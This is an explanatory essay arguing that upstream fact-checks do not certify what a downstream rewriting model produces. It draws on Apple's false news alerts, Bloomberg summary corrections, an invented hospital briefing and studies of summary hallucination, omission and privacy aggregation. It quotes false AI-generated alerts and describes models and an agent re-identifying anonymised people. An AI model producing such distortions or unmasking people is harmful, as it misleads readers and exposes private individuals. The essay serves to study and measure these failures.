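# Does checking a model's inputs certify what a downstream rewriter produces?

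## Pipelines that check first and rewrite afterwards

In many AI writing systems, people or software first check the facts. A language model then turns the checked material into the text that readers get, by summarizing, paraphrasing or translating it, or by combining it with other material. The model (or person) that produces this text is the rewriter. Upstream checks are done on the material before the rewriter receives it, and downstream checks are done on the rewriter's output. Many pipelines have only upstream checks, so their readers get a text that nobody has checked and can easily mistake it for the checked material it was made from.

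### Apple's summaries of the news

In the autumn of 2024 Apple released Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its newer phones, tablets and computers. One of them condenses an app's notifications into a single alert, which lets users, in Apple's words, "scan them for key details". For a news app, the input was headlines that a newsroom had written and edited.

The feature reached the UK in December 2024. Within days, some readers saw an alert under the name of BBC News that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reproduces the alert alongside the real notification, which began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" and went on to his fight against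 extradition to New York. The original mentioned the shooting only to identify Mangione, but the model seems to have turned it into a new event in which he shot himself. The other two items in the alert, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate, as the BBC noted when it complained to Apple.

Other alerts went wrong in the same way, some of them described in the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*:

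| Outlet and date | The outlet's story | Apple's summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times, November 2024 | The International Criminal Court issues an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu | "Netanyahu arrested" |
| BBC News, December 2024 | Mangione has an angry outburst outside court | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" |
| BBC News, January 2025 | Luke Littler wins his semi-final at the darts world championship | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" |
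| BBC Sport, January 2025 | A gay Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, has an effect on tennis by being open about his sexuality | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" |

(The evidence for the Netanyahu alert is a screenshot from a journalist at ProPublica, an investigative news site, which the BBC could not verify independently. The link between the Nadal alert and the story about Reis da Silva is the BBC's inference, though the word "Brazilian" makes it a safe one, since Nadal is Spanish.)

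None of these summaries looks like a mistake. Each is short and grammatical, and most stay close to the real event, with a warrant changed to an arrest or a semi-final to the final. Readers who saw only the alert had no reason to doubt it, and the BBC's name made it more credible.

Apple did not respond to the BBC's December complaint until 6 January 2025, when it promised an update to make clearer which texts were AI summaries. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, objected that this "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to work out for themselves whether an alert was true. The objection seems right, since a label warns readers but doesn't find errors. More false alerts appeared in the middle of the month, this time under the name of the Washington Post. Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, lists alerts that Pete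 Hegseth had been fired as Secretary of Defense and that the Senate had confirmed Marco Rubio and Pam Bondi, none of which had happened. Apple then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, which the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* describes as a rare U-turn. The suspension began in test versions of Apple's software and reached all users on 27 January, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025).

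Apple later brought the feature back. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users choose whether to switch on news summaries, which appear in italics with a notice that Apple Intelligence wrote them. Apple also added a warning in red about possible errors, which was still in place in August 2026. It is harder to establish whether the summaries have improved. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that its writer used to see about one inaccurate summary a week and could recall none since the feature returned, but this is one person's experience. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) found that Apple's model invented an association in 15% of 900 ambiguous social scenarios. Those scenarios were not news headlines, so the figure does not carry over to news alerts.

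The BBC probably could not have caught the errors beforehand. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, understood the summaries to come from a small model running on the phone. The BBC pointed out that most people's summaries are probably unique, because each phone receives a different combination of alerts. There was therefore no single "Apple version" of a BBC headline for an editor to approve. Willison concluded that nobody should hand headline summaries to a language model without human review. That rule is reasonable, but a design like Apple's has no step at which a person could review the summaries.

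### The common pipeline, and why its last step goes unchecked

Apple's feature is a short version of a common design, with the newsroom doing the checking and the phone doing the rewriting. A longer version, of the kind a company might build to produce reports or briefings, usually runs as follows:

1. A search tool retrieves documents on the subject.
2. A model extracts short factual statements from them.
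3. A person or another model checks each statement against the document it came from, and throws out the ones that fail.
4. A model writes the final text from the statements that are left.
5. Sometimes another model translates that text.

Deep research systems, in which AI agents search the web and write long reports with citations, follow elaborate versions of the same plan.

Checking is easier at step 3 because the checker only has to compare one short statement with one passage and answer one question. A finished page is much harder to check. The checker first has to find the sentences that state facts and then trace each one to its passage, and a single sentence may draw on three passages. Early checking also keeps other stages from building on bad material. A wrong figure that gets through step 2 can end up in a calculation, then in a recommendation, then in the title. Failures are also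 easier to fix at step 3, because the team can delete a bad statement from a list, whereas a bad sentence in a finished text needs rewriting and the new sentence may be wrong too.

Teams leave the last step unchecked for several reasons. Writing looks like a matter of wording, because the facts have already been checked. The team has also told the model to use only those facts, and can easily mistake that instruction for a guarantee. A second round of checking also takes time and money. An alert that has to appear within seconds leaves little time for it, and a translation needs a checker who reads both languages.

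Often, too, the organization that checks is not the one that rewrites. Google's Discover feed, a stream of recommended articles, has put AI-written headlines on other publishers' stories. The Decoder reports that the technology site Ars Technica warned readers in a headline not to expect a console-like price for Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer. Google replaced that headline with "Steam Machine price revealed", although the article did not reveal the price. Ars Technica had no part in the new headline, yet Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) points out that readers may well blame the publisher, since these stories look almost the same as ordinary ones in the feed.

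The problem can also arise within a single company. Bloomberg puts AI summaries on its own articles and says its journalists have full control over whether a summary appears. Roush (2025), in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*, relays a New York Times report that the company had to correct at least three dozen of them in the first three months of 2025. In one case, the article correctly reported when President Trump would announce tariffs on cars, but the summary above it gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. The Washington Times (2025) found another summary that wrongly described the United Steelworkers union as opposing a mill owner's plans. Bloomberg responded that 99% of its summaries meet its editorial standards. Both figures can be right, since 36 bad summaries would be 1% of 3,600. But these errors reached readers even though someone in the newsroom had the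 power to stop them, so having the power to check a text evidently doesn't ensure that it gets checked.

### A hospital briefing

An invented example will make the parts easier to follow. A hospital wants a one-page briefing for its ward staff on a drug that might prevent falls. A model reads the report of the drug's trial and extracts 40 statements from it. A pharmacist compares all 40 with the report, corrects a few, and signs the list. A second model turns the list into the briefing. A third translates the briefing into Spanish, for staff who prefer to read it in that language. Nobody compares either text with the list or with the trial report. Number 17 on the list is:

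> The drug may reduce falls by 22% in adults over 65.

The 22% is the difference in falls between people in the trial who took the drug and those who took a placebo. The claim is hedged ("may reduce falls") because the trial was too small to settle the matter. Its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) ran from 41% fewer falls to 3% more, so the drug might have no effect. The claim is limited to "adults over 65" because the trial enrolled nobody younger, so it gives a doctor no evidence about a 50-year-old patient.

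A list of 40 such statements would be tedious to read, so the second model merges some, drops others and smooths the wording of the rest. Suppose it rewrites statement 17 as "The drug reduces falls by 22% in older patients". The 22% figure is unchanged, but the hedge is gone and "older patients" could mean anyone past 50. The new sentence reads better than the original, and in most meetings no one would question it.

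### The basic terms

A *claim* is one statement small enough to be true or false by itself. The New York Times alert that included "Netanyahu arrested" also said that the actor Jussie Smollett's conviction had been overturned and that Matt Gaetz had withdrawn from consideration for office. A checker has to judge the three claims in that line separately, because one was false and the others were true. Number 17 on the hospital's list is also a claim, but "It reduces them by 22%" only becomes one when somebody specifies what "it" and "them" are.

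A passage *entails* a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. "The drug may reduce falls by 22% in adults over 65" entails that the drug may reduce falls in adults over 65. It doesn't entail that the drug does reduce falls, or that it may reduce them in adults generally. Narrowing the scope is no safer than widening it, because the 22% is an average over everyone in the trial, and the effect in people over 80 could be larger or smaller. Much of checking a text consists of testing each sentence for entailment.

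*Faithfulness* is agreement between a text and its source, whether or not the source is true. *Factuality* is agreement between a text and the world. On the morning of 3 January 2025, the darts alert "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" was unfaithful to the BBC's story, which was about a semi-final, and it was also false. When Littler won the final that evening, the alert became true but remained unfaithful to the story. It is more common for a summary to be faithful but false because it accurately repeats a mistake in its source.

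*Hallucination* is content in the output that the input contradicts or does not support, such as the claim that Mangione shot himself. People often use the word for anything a model makes up, but the narrower meaning is more useful for checking a rewriter because it depends only on the input and output. A hallucination in this sense can be true, as the claim about Littler's title was by the end of that day.

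An *inherited error* is already in the material the rewriter receives, while an *introduced error* is one the rewriter makes from correct material. Suppose the trial found 22% but a briefing gives 32%. If the pharmacist overlooked a slip and signed a list with 32%, the briefing inherited the error. If the list had 22%, the rewriter introduced it. A nurse reading the briefing could not tell which had happened, but the remedies are different. A better check of the list could prevent the inherited error but not the introduced one.

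The *recall* of a check is the share of the errors present that the check finds. If the Spanish briefing contains ten errors and a bilingual nurse finds seven, the recall of the nurse's check is 70%. The number of errors found means little without the total, which is usually unknown. Bloomberg's three dozen corrections, for instance, include only the errors that somebody noticed. A team can measure recall by planting errors in a text and counting how many the check finds. The pharmacist might find nearly every error planted in the list of 40 and still have a recall of zero for the errors in the briefing, because those errors did not exist when the pharmacist signed.

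## Working out what an upstream check certifies

The pharmacist in the hospital example signed a list of 40 statements, but the ward staff read a briefing. To trust the briefing because of the signature, they need an argument with two premises. Here *x* is the checked material, *T* is the rewriter and *T*(*x*) is the text it produces. *P* is the property the check tested for, for instance that every claim agrees with the trial report.

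1. *x* has property *P*.
2. If *x* has *P*, then *T*(*x*) has *P*.
3. Therefore *T*(*x*) has *P*.

The pharmacist's check of the list supports the first premise. The second premise is about the rewriter, so checking the list, however carefully, provides no evidence for it. If the second premise holds for every input, the rewriter *preserves* *P*. A team that relies on the signature alone assumes that the rewriter preserves *P*, usually without having tested it.

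Software engineers have the same problem with compilers, the programs that translate the code people write (source code) into instructions that a processor can run. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, points out that engineers who prove safety-critical software correct almost always prove it about the source code. A bug in the compiler can then invalidate everything they proved. Leroy writes the missing premise as a formula:

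S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec

Here S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and Spec is what the software has to do. If S meets Spec, C must meet it too.

Some research on AI writing states this premise openly. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4 answer a question, split the answer into claims, and score each claim for how likely it was to be true. Their method deletes the claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a paragraph. A statistical technique called conformal prediction uses a sample of hand-marked answers to set the threshold, so that the probability that all the surviving claims are true is at a chosen level, such as 80%. On short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, and about half of the claims survived.

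However, the hand marking covered claims, not merged paragraphs. To extend the guarantee to the paragraph, Mohri and Hashimoto assume that the truth entails the merged text exactly when it entails each claim that went into it, so the merger adds nothing and loses nothing. They call this assumption, which is premise 2, natural, but the merger was GPT-4 following a prompt. For one variant of the method, they suggest showing readers the claims beside the paragraph so that they can check the merging themselves.

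Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, built a similar pipeline with a newer model, gpt-5-nano, as the merger. Their basic factuality score counts an answer as factual when every claim that passed the filter and went into the merger is factual. It therefore doesn't measure whether the merged text that the user reads is factual.

### When the upstream check is enough

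Relying on the upstream check is most justified when the rewriter copies. If it picks statements from the pharmacist's list and prints them word for word, the pharmacist has approved every sentence in the briefing. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes conformal filtering in which the response consists of the claims that survive the filter, so there is no merging step to trust. A template that puts checked numbers into fixed sentences is nearly as safe, provided somebody has checked the template.

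Copying a claim preserves its meaning only if the claim makes sense alone. In "It reduces them by 22%", the meaning of "it" and "them" depends on the preceding sentence, which the rewriter may change. Copying also protects only the properties of individual claims, so the rewriter can still omit claims or change their order.

It is riskier to rely on the upstream check on the grounds that the rewriter "barely changes" its input, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on the meaning. Deleting "may" from statement 17 was a tiny edit, but it made an unsettled result sound established. Small edits are safe only if they cannot change the meaning, as with a new font.

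Relying on the upstream check can also be reasonable when the rewriter does reword, because the rewriter may add few errors compared with those already in the material. If the extraction model gets one statement in five wrong, a rewriter that damages one in 200 is a minor worry, and a team with a small budget should spend it on checking the list. The strength of this argument depends on three rates.

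### The errors that a perfect check leaves

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false before anyone checks it, *r*₁ the recall of the upstream check, and *q* the probability that the rewriter turns a true claim into a false one. The check finds a share *r*₁ of the false claims and the team corrects them, which leaves a share *p*(1 − *r*₁) of the list false. The rewriter passes these on. It also corrupts a share *q* of the claims that were true when it received them. The error rate in the final text is therefore

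*p*(1 − *r*₁) + *q*[1 − *p*(1 − *r*₁)]

When both rates are small, the bracket is close to 1, so the result is about

*p*(1 − *r*₁) + *q*

The upstream check affects only the first term. Suppose that 10% of the extracted claims are false and the rewriter corrupts 2%:

| Recall of the upstream check | False claims left on the list | False claims in the final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 12% |
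| 50% | 5% | 7% |
| 90% | 1% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% | 2% |

The check is worth having, since 90% recall cuts the final error rate from 12% to 3%. Raising recall from 90% to 100%, which may well take the most effort, only cuts it further to 2%. No improvement to the check can bring the error rate below *q*.

Even a low floor can leave errors in most documents. If the rewriter corrupts each claim independently with probability *q*, the probability that a text with *n* claims has no introduced errors is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For the hospital's 40 claims, that is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, when *q* is 1%. When *q* is 3%, it is about 30%, so about seven briefings in ten would contain at least one error that the pharmacist could not have caught. For 95% of briefings to have no introduced errors, *q* would have to be about 0.13%, or one claim in 780.

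These results depend on several assumptions, and some matter more than others.

Whether errors are independent strongly affects the chance of a clean document, but not the average error rate. Suppose a rewriter corrupts 30% of the claims in one briefing out of ten and none in the other nine. Its average is still 3%, but 90% of its briefings are clean, and the bad one has about 12 errors. A team therefore needs to know how the errors cluster as well as how many there are.

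The formula also assumes that the team corrects every error it catches. If the team deletes false claims instead, the list gets shorter and the remaining errors make up a slightly larger share of it. In the 90% row, one claim in 91 would be false instead of one in 100.

A third assumption is that the rewriter never repairs a false claim by accident. A model that had seen the trial report in training might write 22% where the list wrongly had 32%. Such repairs would lower the first term but not the floor, because a perfect list has no false claims to repair.

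Recall may also change with the material, so a figure measured on one kind of document is weak evidence about another. Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in their test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully factual answers fell well below the level the method was supposed to guarantee. Setting the threshold on similarly contaminated data raised the share again, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers.

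*q* as defined counts only damage to claims that were on the list. A rewriter can also add new claims, and anyone who measures *q* should count those too.

### Truth and citations

So far *P* has mostly been the truth of each claim. Rewriting preserves truth whenever the input entails the output, so the rewriter may leave claims out or be vaguer than its source. Mohri and Hashimoto's example is Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. A rewriter that has this fact can safely write that Lincoln was born in Kentucky. Leroy allows compilers similar freedom. The source language sometimes permits several behaviors and the compiler may pick one, so the compiled program need not keep them all, but it must do only what the source program could have done.

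Truth is a weak requirement, though, since a rewriter can satisfy it by writing nothing. Chen and colleagues note that an empty answer counts as factual by convention, and Leroy notes that a compiler that rejects every program is formally a verified one. Some deletions are also easy to mistake for safe omissions. Deleting only the "may" from statement 17 does not preserve truth, although leaving out the whole statement does.

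Rewriting can break a claim's support by a cited source more easily than its truth, because support depends on the claim and its source staying together. Suppose each statement on the hospital's list carries a page number from the trial report. Statement 17 comes from page 6, and another statement, that dizziness was more common with the drug, comes from page 9. The rewriter merges them into "The drug may reduce falls by 22% in adults over 65, but dizziness was more common (p. 9)". Both halves of the sentence are true, but a nurse who turns to page 9 will find nothing about falls.

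Merging sources can also produce a claim that no single source supports. If one report gives the number of falls on a ward and another gives the number of patients, a rewriter can correctly work out the number of falls per patient. That rate follows only from the two reports together, so citing only one would mislead.

### Properties of parts and properties of wholes

Other properties belong to the text as a whole, and a text can lack them even when every part passes. Privacy is the best-studied case. A ZIP code, birth date or gender alone does not identify anyone, but *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that the three together are unique for about 87% of the US population. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 63% to 87%, drawing on a second study. Even at the lower figure, a reviewer who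 approved each field separately would, for most people, approve a record that identifies them.

The same thing happens when AI agents hold different pieces of information. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example in which one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. They can then infer that he is worried about his heart, although no single agent disclosed this.

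Patil and colleagues tested ways for the agents to protect such facts. Agents that simply reasoned about each question before answering blocked only 31–39% of the sensitive ones in tests with two of the models. When the agents pooled their records of what the questioner had already learned, and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86–90%. The large difference suggests that it helps to judge the combination. (Pooling was not the only method that worked. Agents that estimated the questioner's knowledge separately also blocked about 90% or more, but they refused more harmless requests.)

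A rewriter that combines material pieces together information that a questioner would otherwise have to piece together, even when nobody intends harm. If three departments each approve one table and a model writes a customer profile from all three, the profile may explicitly state something that no department would have released.

Removing names from the input doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining details can identify a person. Oh and colleagues hid personal details in court judgments and online posts, then asked a model to infer them from what was left. Even with over 90% of the sensitive passages masked, as little as 33% of the personal information could stay protected. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to identify the people behind pseudonymous online accounts, work that would take a human investigator hours.

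A model may also supply a name that its input lacks. Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public profiles, and asked models to name the person in each. Three open-weight models named 15–28% correctly without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. When Wen and Li masked the names and other entities in a sample of interviews that models had already solved, at least one model still solved 85.3% of them. The models were told to identify people, so these figures show what a rewriter could do, not how often an ordinary summarizer would do it. Still, a summarizer that recognizes the subject of an interview could add the name, or an identifying detail, to a text that contained neither.

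Telling the model to protect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%, but 58% of the answers that withheld the name still described what made the person distinctive. A downstream check that searched only for names would pass those answers.

Whether a text gives a fair overall impression also depends on the text as a whole. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a story about Amy, Mike and John. In the true version, Mike is violent, Amy and Mike break up, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version presents the same true events in a different order, so that her outing with John seems to provoke the violence and the reader blames Amy.

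Zheng and colleagues produced 1,303 sets of such texts from summaries of books and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote the shuffled events as a smooth narrative. They then tested whether automatic checkers would score the faithful summary above the misleading one. On their scale, guessing would score 50 and a perfect checker would score 100. FactScore, which splits a text into small facts and checks each separately, scored 50.45. The best checker, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text at once, scored 64.23.

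Today's models would probably do better than GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024. But a better model would not help FactScore much, because the two versions contain nearly the same facts and FactScore does not check their order. When Zheng and colleagues added a check of the order of events, their method beat existing fact-by-fact methods by over 8%.

Similarly, a filter that removes a false step from an argument can leave the later steps unsupported, even if each of them is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore replaces Mohri and Hashimoto's condition, that a text is factual when each of its claims is, with one that accounts for how the claims depend on each other. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) sensibly treats checking each claim separately as good enough for recalling facts, as in a biography, but not for arguments in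 which one statement has to justify the next.

Even the copying rewriter could fill the hospital's page with the drug's benefits, all copied exactly from the signed list, and leave out the dizziness and the confidence interval that includes zero effect. The pharmacist would find no false sentence, so someone would have to read the whole page to notice the omissions.

### Proving the rewriter correct, or checking each output

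Engineers have found two ways to establish premise 2 for compilers. One is to prove, once, that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program. Leroy did this for CompCert, a compiler for most of the C programming language, by proving that it either reports an error or produces code that behaves as the source program prescribes. The compiler and proof total 42,000 lines in Coq, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof, and the work took about three person-years. Leroy could prove each of CompCert's 14 translation stages correct separately, because the whole sequence preserves meaning if every stage does.

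The other way is to check each output. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman objected that proving a compiler correct tends to freeze its design, since even a minor change means redoing the proof. They proposed instead comparing the compiler's input with its output after every run, regardless of how the compiler produced that output. Their tool either produces a proof that the two correspond, which a second, much simpler program then checks, or finds a case in which they behave differently.

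The two methods can work together. One stage of CompCert assigns a program's variables to the processor's few storage slots (registers) so that no two variables needed at the same time share one. A good procedure for this is hard to prove correct, but its answer is easy to check because the checker only has to look for clashes. Leroy therefore used an unproved procedure with a proved checker, and the compiler stops if the check fails. He shows that this gives as strong a guarantee as proving the procedure itself.

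The first method is not available for a language model because stating the theorem requires a mathematical definition of what every sentence means, and English has no agreed definition of this kind. CompCert had one for each of its languages, though even there Leroy thought the most delicate remaining question was whether the definitions matched what programmers understand by the code. The theorem is also false for many rewriters. Apple's false alert that Luigi Mangione had shot himself is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to disprove a universal claim. A team can measure how often a model preserves meaning, but this gives a value of *q*, not a proof that *q* is zero.

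A weaker form of the second method is available. A checker can compare a briefing with the signed list without knowing anything about the model that wrote the briefing, so the check can still be used when the team changes models. The checker can also look for the kind of counterexample that Pnueli and colleagues' tool produces. For instance, if the drug has no effect, statement 17 is still a fair account of an inconclusive trial, but the version without "may" is false.

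A downstream check on ordinary prose lacks a proof. To prove a translation correct, Pnueli and colleagues needed a common mathematical framework for both languages and an exact definition of a correct translation. For ordinary prose, a person or a model has to judge entailment, and either can be wrong. Leroy similarly notes that an unproved checker for a compiler adds confidence but gives no guarantee. A downstream check therefore has its own recall, which somebody has to measure. But it can detect the errors that make up *q*, which no upstream check can do.

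Some narrow properties of prose allow an exact check, much like the one for registers. For example, a program can confirm that every number in the Spanish briefing also appears on the pharmacist's list. It would catch a change from 22% to 32%, but not the omission of the word "may".

### Time of check and time of use

The rewriting problem sounds like a well-known flaw in computer security called *time-of-check to time-of-use*, in which a program checks a condition and then acts on it, but the condition changes in between. For example, an AI agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book it after a colleague has taken it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 realistic tasks for AI agents and judged 56 of them open to this flaw.

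The standard remedy is to combine the check and the action into a single step, so that nothing can come between them. When Lilienthal and Hong did this for pairs of agent actions, the average gap shrank from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw resembles rewriting because in both cases someone relies on a check that no longer describes what they are using. The flaw arises when something outside the program changes the material between the check and the use, whereas the hospital's pipeline makes a new text from an unchanged signed list, as its designers intended. The remedy is therefore different too, since locking the list away or running the rewriter a millisecond after the pharmacist signs would not help.

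A pipeline can have both problems. If the trial's authors correct their report after the pharmacist has signed but before the briefing goes out, the list is out of date. A shorter delay between signing and sending would make that less likely, but it wouldn't restore the missing "may".

A less famous flaw, *CWE-179* in MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses, is a closer match. It occurs when a program checks its input too early and then modifies it. In one example, a program tries to keep users out of folders that are not theirs by rejecting any folder name containing "..", which means "go up one level". It then deletes every "~" from the name. An attacker types ".~.", which passes the check, and the deletion turns it into "..". The check and the deletion each work correctly, but they run in the wrong order.

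MITRE advises checking the input after the program has finished changing it. This takes almost no extra work for folder names, because the same test works just as well on the modified name. The pharmacist's test of single statements is harder to apply to a finished page.

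## Measuring what summarizing and paraphrasing change

No upstream check can reduce the rewriter's own error rate, *q*, which varies with the model, the instructions, the material and the evaluator's definition of an error. It is simplest to measure with one source text and one rewriting step, such as summarizing a trial report or paraphrasing a sentence.

### The kinds of introduced error

Statement 17 on the hospital's list reads "The drug may reduce falls by 22% in adults over 65". A rewriter could damage it in at least six ways:

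| Kind of error | What the briefing might say |
| --- | --- |
| Swapped name or number | The drug may reduce falls by 32% in adults over 65. |
| Reversed relation | Adults over 65 may have 22% fewer falls on the placebo than on the drug. |
| Added background knowledge | The drug may reduce falls, a leading cause of injury in old age, by 22% in adults over 65. |
| Omitted condition | The drug may reduce falls by 22%. |
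| Lost hedge | The drug reduces falls by 22% in adults over 65. |
| Widened scope | The drug may reduce falls by 22% in older patients. |

Omissions and scope changes overlap, since omitting a condition usually widens the scope too. Counting them separately is still useful because a checker can spot a missing phrase more easily than a slightly looser one.

Swapped details are common where a text is full of similar terms. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on thrombectomy, an operation to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. Four small models had hallucination rates of 23–25%. Of those hallucinations, 45% concerned the side of the body and 31% the vessel the surgeon had reopened. These words are easy to swap because a report mentions left and right many times and the wrong one fits the sentence just as well.

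Other errors change how the facts relate to each other. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* examined 31 summaries of phone calls between doctors about heart attack patients. Several times, a summary reported that a patient had received a drug when the doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready. Two summaries listed events in the wrong order. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model's summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to "worsening control". According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the blood test that would have shown worsening control had not yet been done.

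### Additions that happen to be true

Added background knowledge is different from the other errors in the table because the new sentence may well be true. FaithBench, a benchmark from 2024 in which people labelled summaries by ten models, therefore separates *benign* hallucinations from *unwanted* ones. A benign hallucination has no support in the source, but common sense or general knowledge supports it and a reader might even welcome it. (FaithBench's error rates are of mainly historical interest. The models are old, and its makers deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.)

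*Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a news story about a woman in custody at a hospital in Belfast. One summary adds that Belfast is in the United Kingdom, and another adds that it is in America. The story contains neither statement, so both are hallucinations, but only the second is false.

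A sentence the model adds is uncertified even if it is true. The pharmacist approved 40 statements, and the one about falls being a leading cause of injury wasn't among them. If that statement is true, it is because the model's training happened to supply a correct fact. Additions from the same source will be false when what the model learned is wrong or out of date. Adding a "usual dose" that changed last year could do harm, though a remark about Belfast will not.

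In medicine, people disagree about whether a model's inferences should count as fabrication. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), apparently by a company that sells clinical documentation software, argues that strict counts treat ordinary medical inference as fabrication. The study of phone calls gives this some support. When the model inferred from a patient's vital signs that the circulation was stable, the raters marked the inference as a hallucination, although they did not report it as inaccurate. But the model also inferred a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, from a patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis. No doctor on the call had made that diagnosis. A doctor who reads it in the summary will probably assume that a colleague did, which is a good reason to count even plausible inferences. A team can record them under a separate label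 and decide later which to accept.

### How often summaries contain unsupported content

The best-known running count of hallucinated summaries is a leaderboard kept by Vectara, a company that also sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Vectara gives each model about 7,700 articles, ranging from news stories to technical manuals, and instructs it to use only the information in the passage, infer nothing, and write at most a fifth of the original length. Vectara's own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count against a model, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized.

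When Vectara introduced this set of articles in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then new, reached 13.6%. All of these models now have successors, so the figures are more useful for judging the size of the problem than for choosing a model. A small, cheap model did better than several of the most capable ones, possibly because stronger models draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids and the detector may penalize even when they are sound. Rates were higher for long articles and for technical ones.

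The results warrant caution because the articles are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, and because the score's accuracy depends on the detector's. Vectara also benefits commercially if hallucination looks like a serious problem, but it has no obvious reason to favor one model over another.

Vectara's second method, FaithJudge, gives a model judge examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents it as a response to the limitations of existing detectors. The tasks include answering questions and describing data as well as summarizing. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for twelve models, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B. GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate of the ten models in FaithBench, is at 15.9%.

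These rates are per text, whereas *q* is per claim. If a summary contains ten claims and errors are independent, a 10% chance of at least one bad claim corresponds to a *q* of about 1%. On the same assumptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% converts to about 0.3% per claim, and Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% to about 1.5%. These rough conversions suggest that a *q* of 1% was realistic for a good model on general material in 2025. At that rate, by the formula in the previous section, about a third of the hospital's 40-claim briefings would contain an introduced error.

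Small models can do much worse on specialist material. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a medical model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior) on clinical summaries. The source supported only 61.7% of the model's sentences.

### What clinical summaries leave out

A model can do well on a hallucination leaderboard by writing short, cautious summaries that omit half the important information. Omissions don't count toward *q* either, so a team has to measure them separately, as medical researchers often do.

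*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a test at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a physician and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The model's summaries were similar in correctness and more concise, but less complete, with a median completeness score of 4.5 out of 5 against the physicians' 5. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. They rejected nine of the model's summaries, about 3%.

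Scores like these can hide a lot of missing material. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents software that compares a model-written summary of a hospital stay with the patient's record and ranks the facts that seem to be missing. Two doctors separately reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. In 24 of the 25, both doctors confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission, and the average was 2.8 per summary. The true number may be higher, since the doctors saw only ten candidates per summary.

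The count also depends on how the search is done. When a pipeline built on GPT-5 mini proposed the candidates for the same 25 summaries, both doctors confirmed an omission in only 12. Model judges seem particularly weak at finding what is absent, as the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) indicates. A low omission rate may therefore mean only that the search missed omissions.

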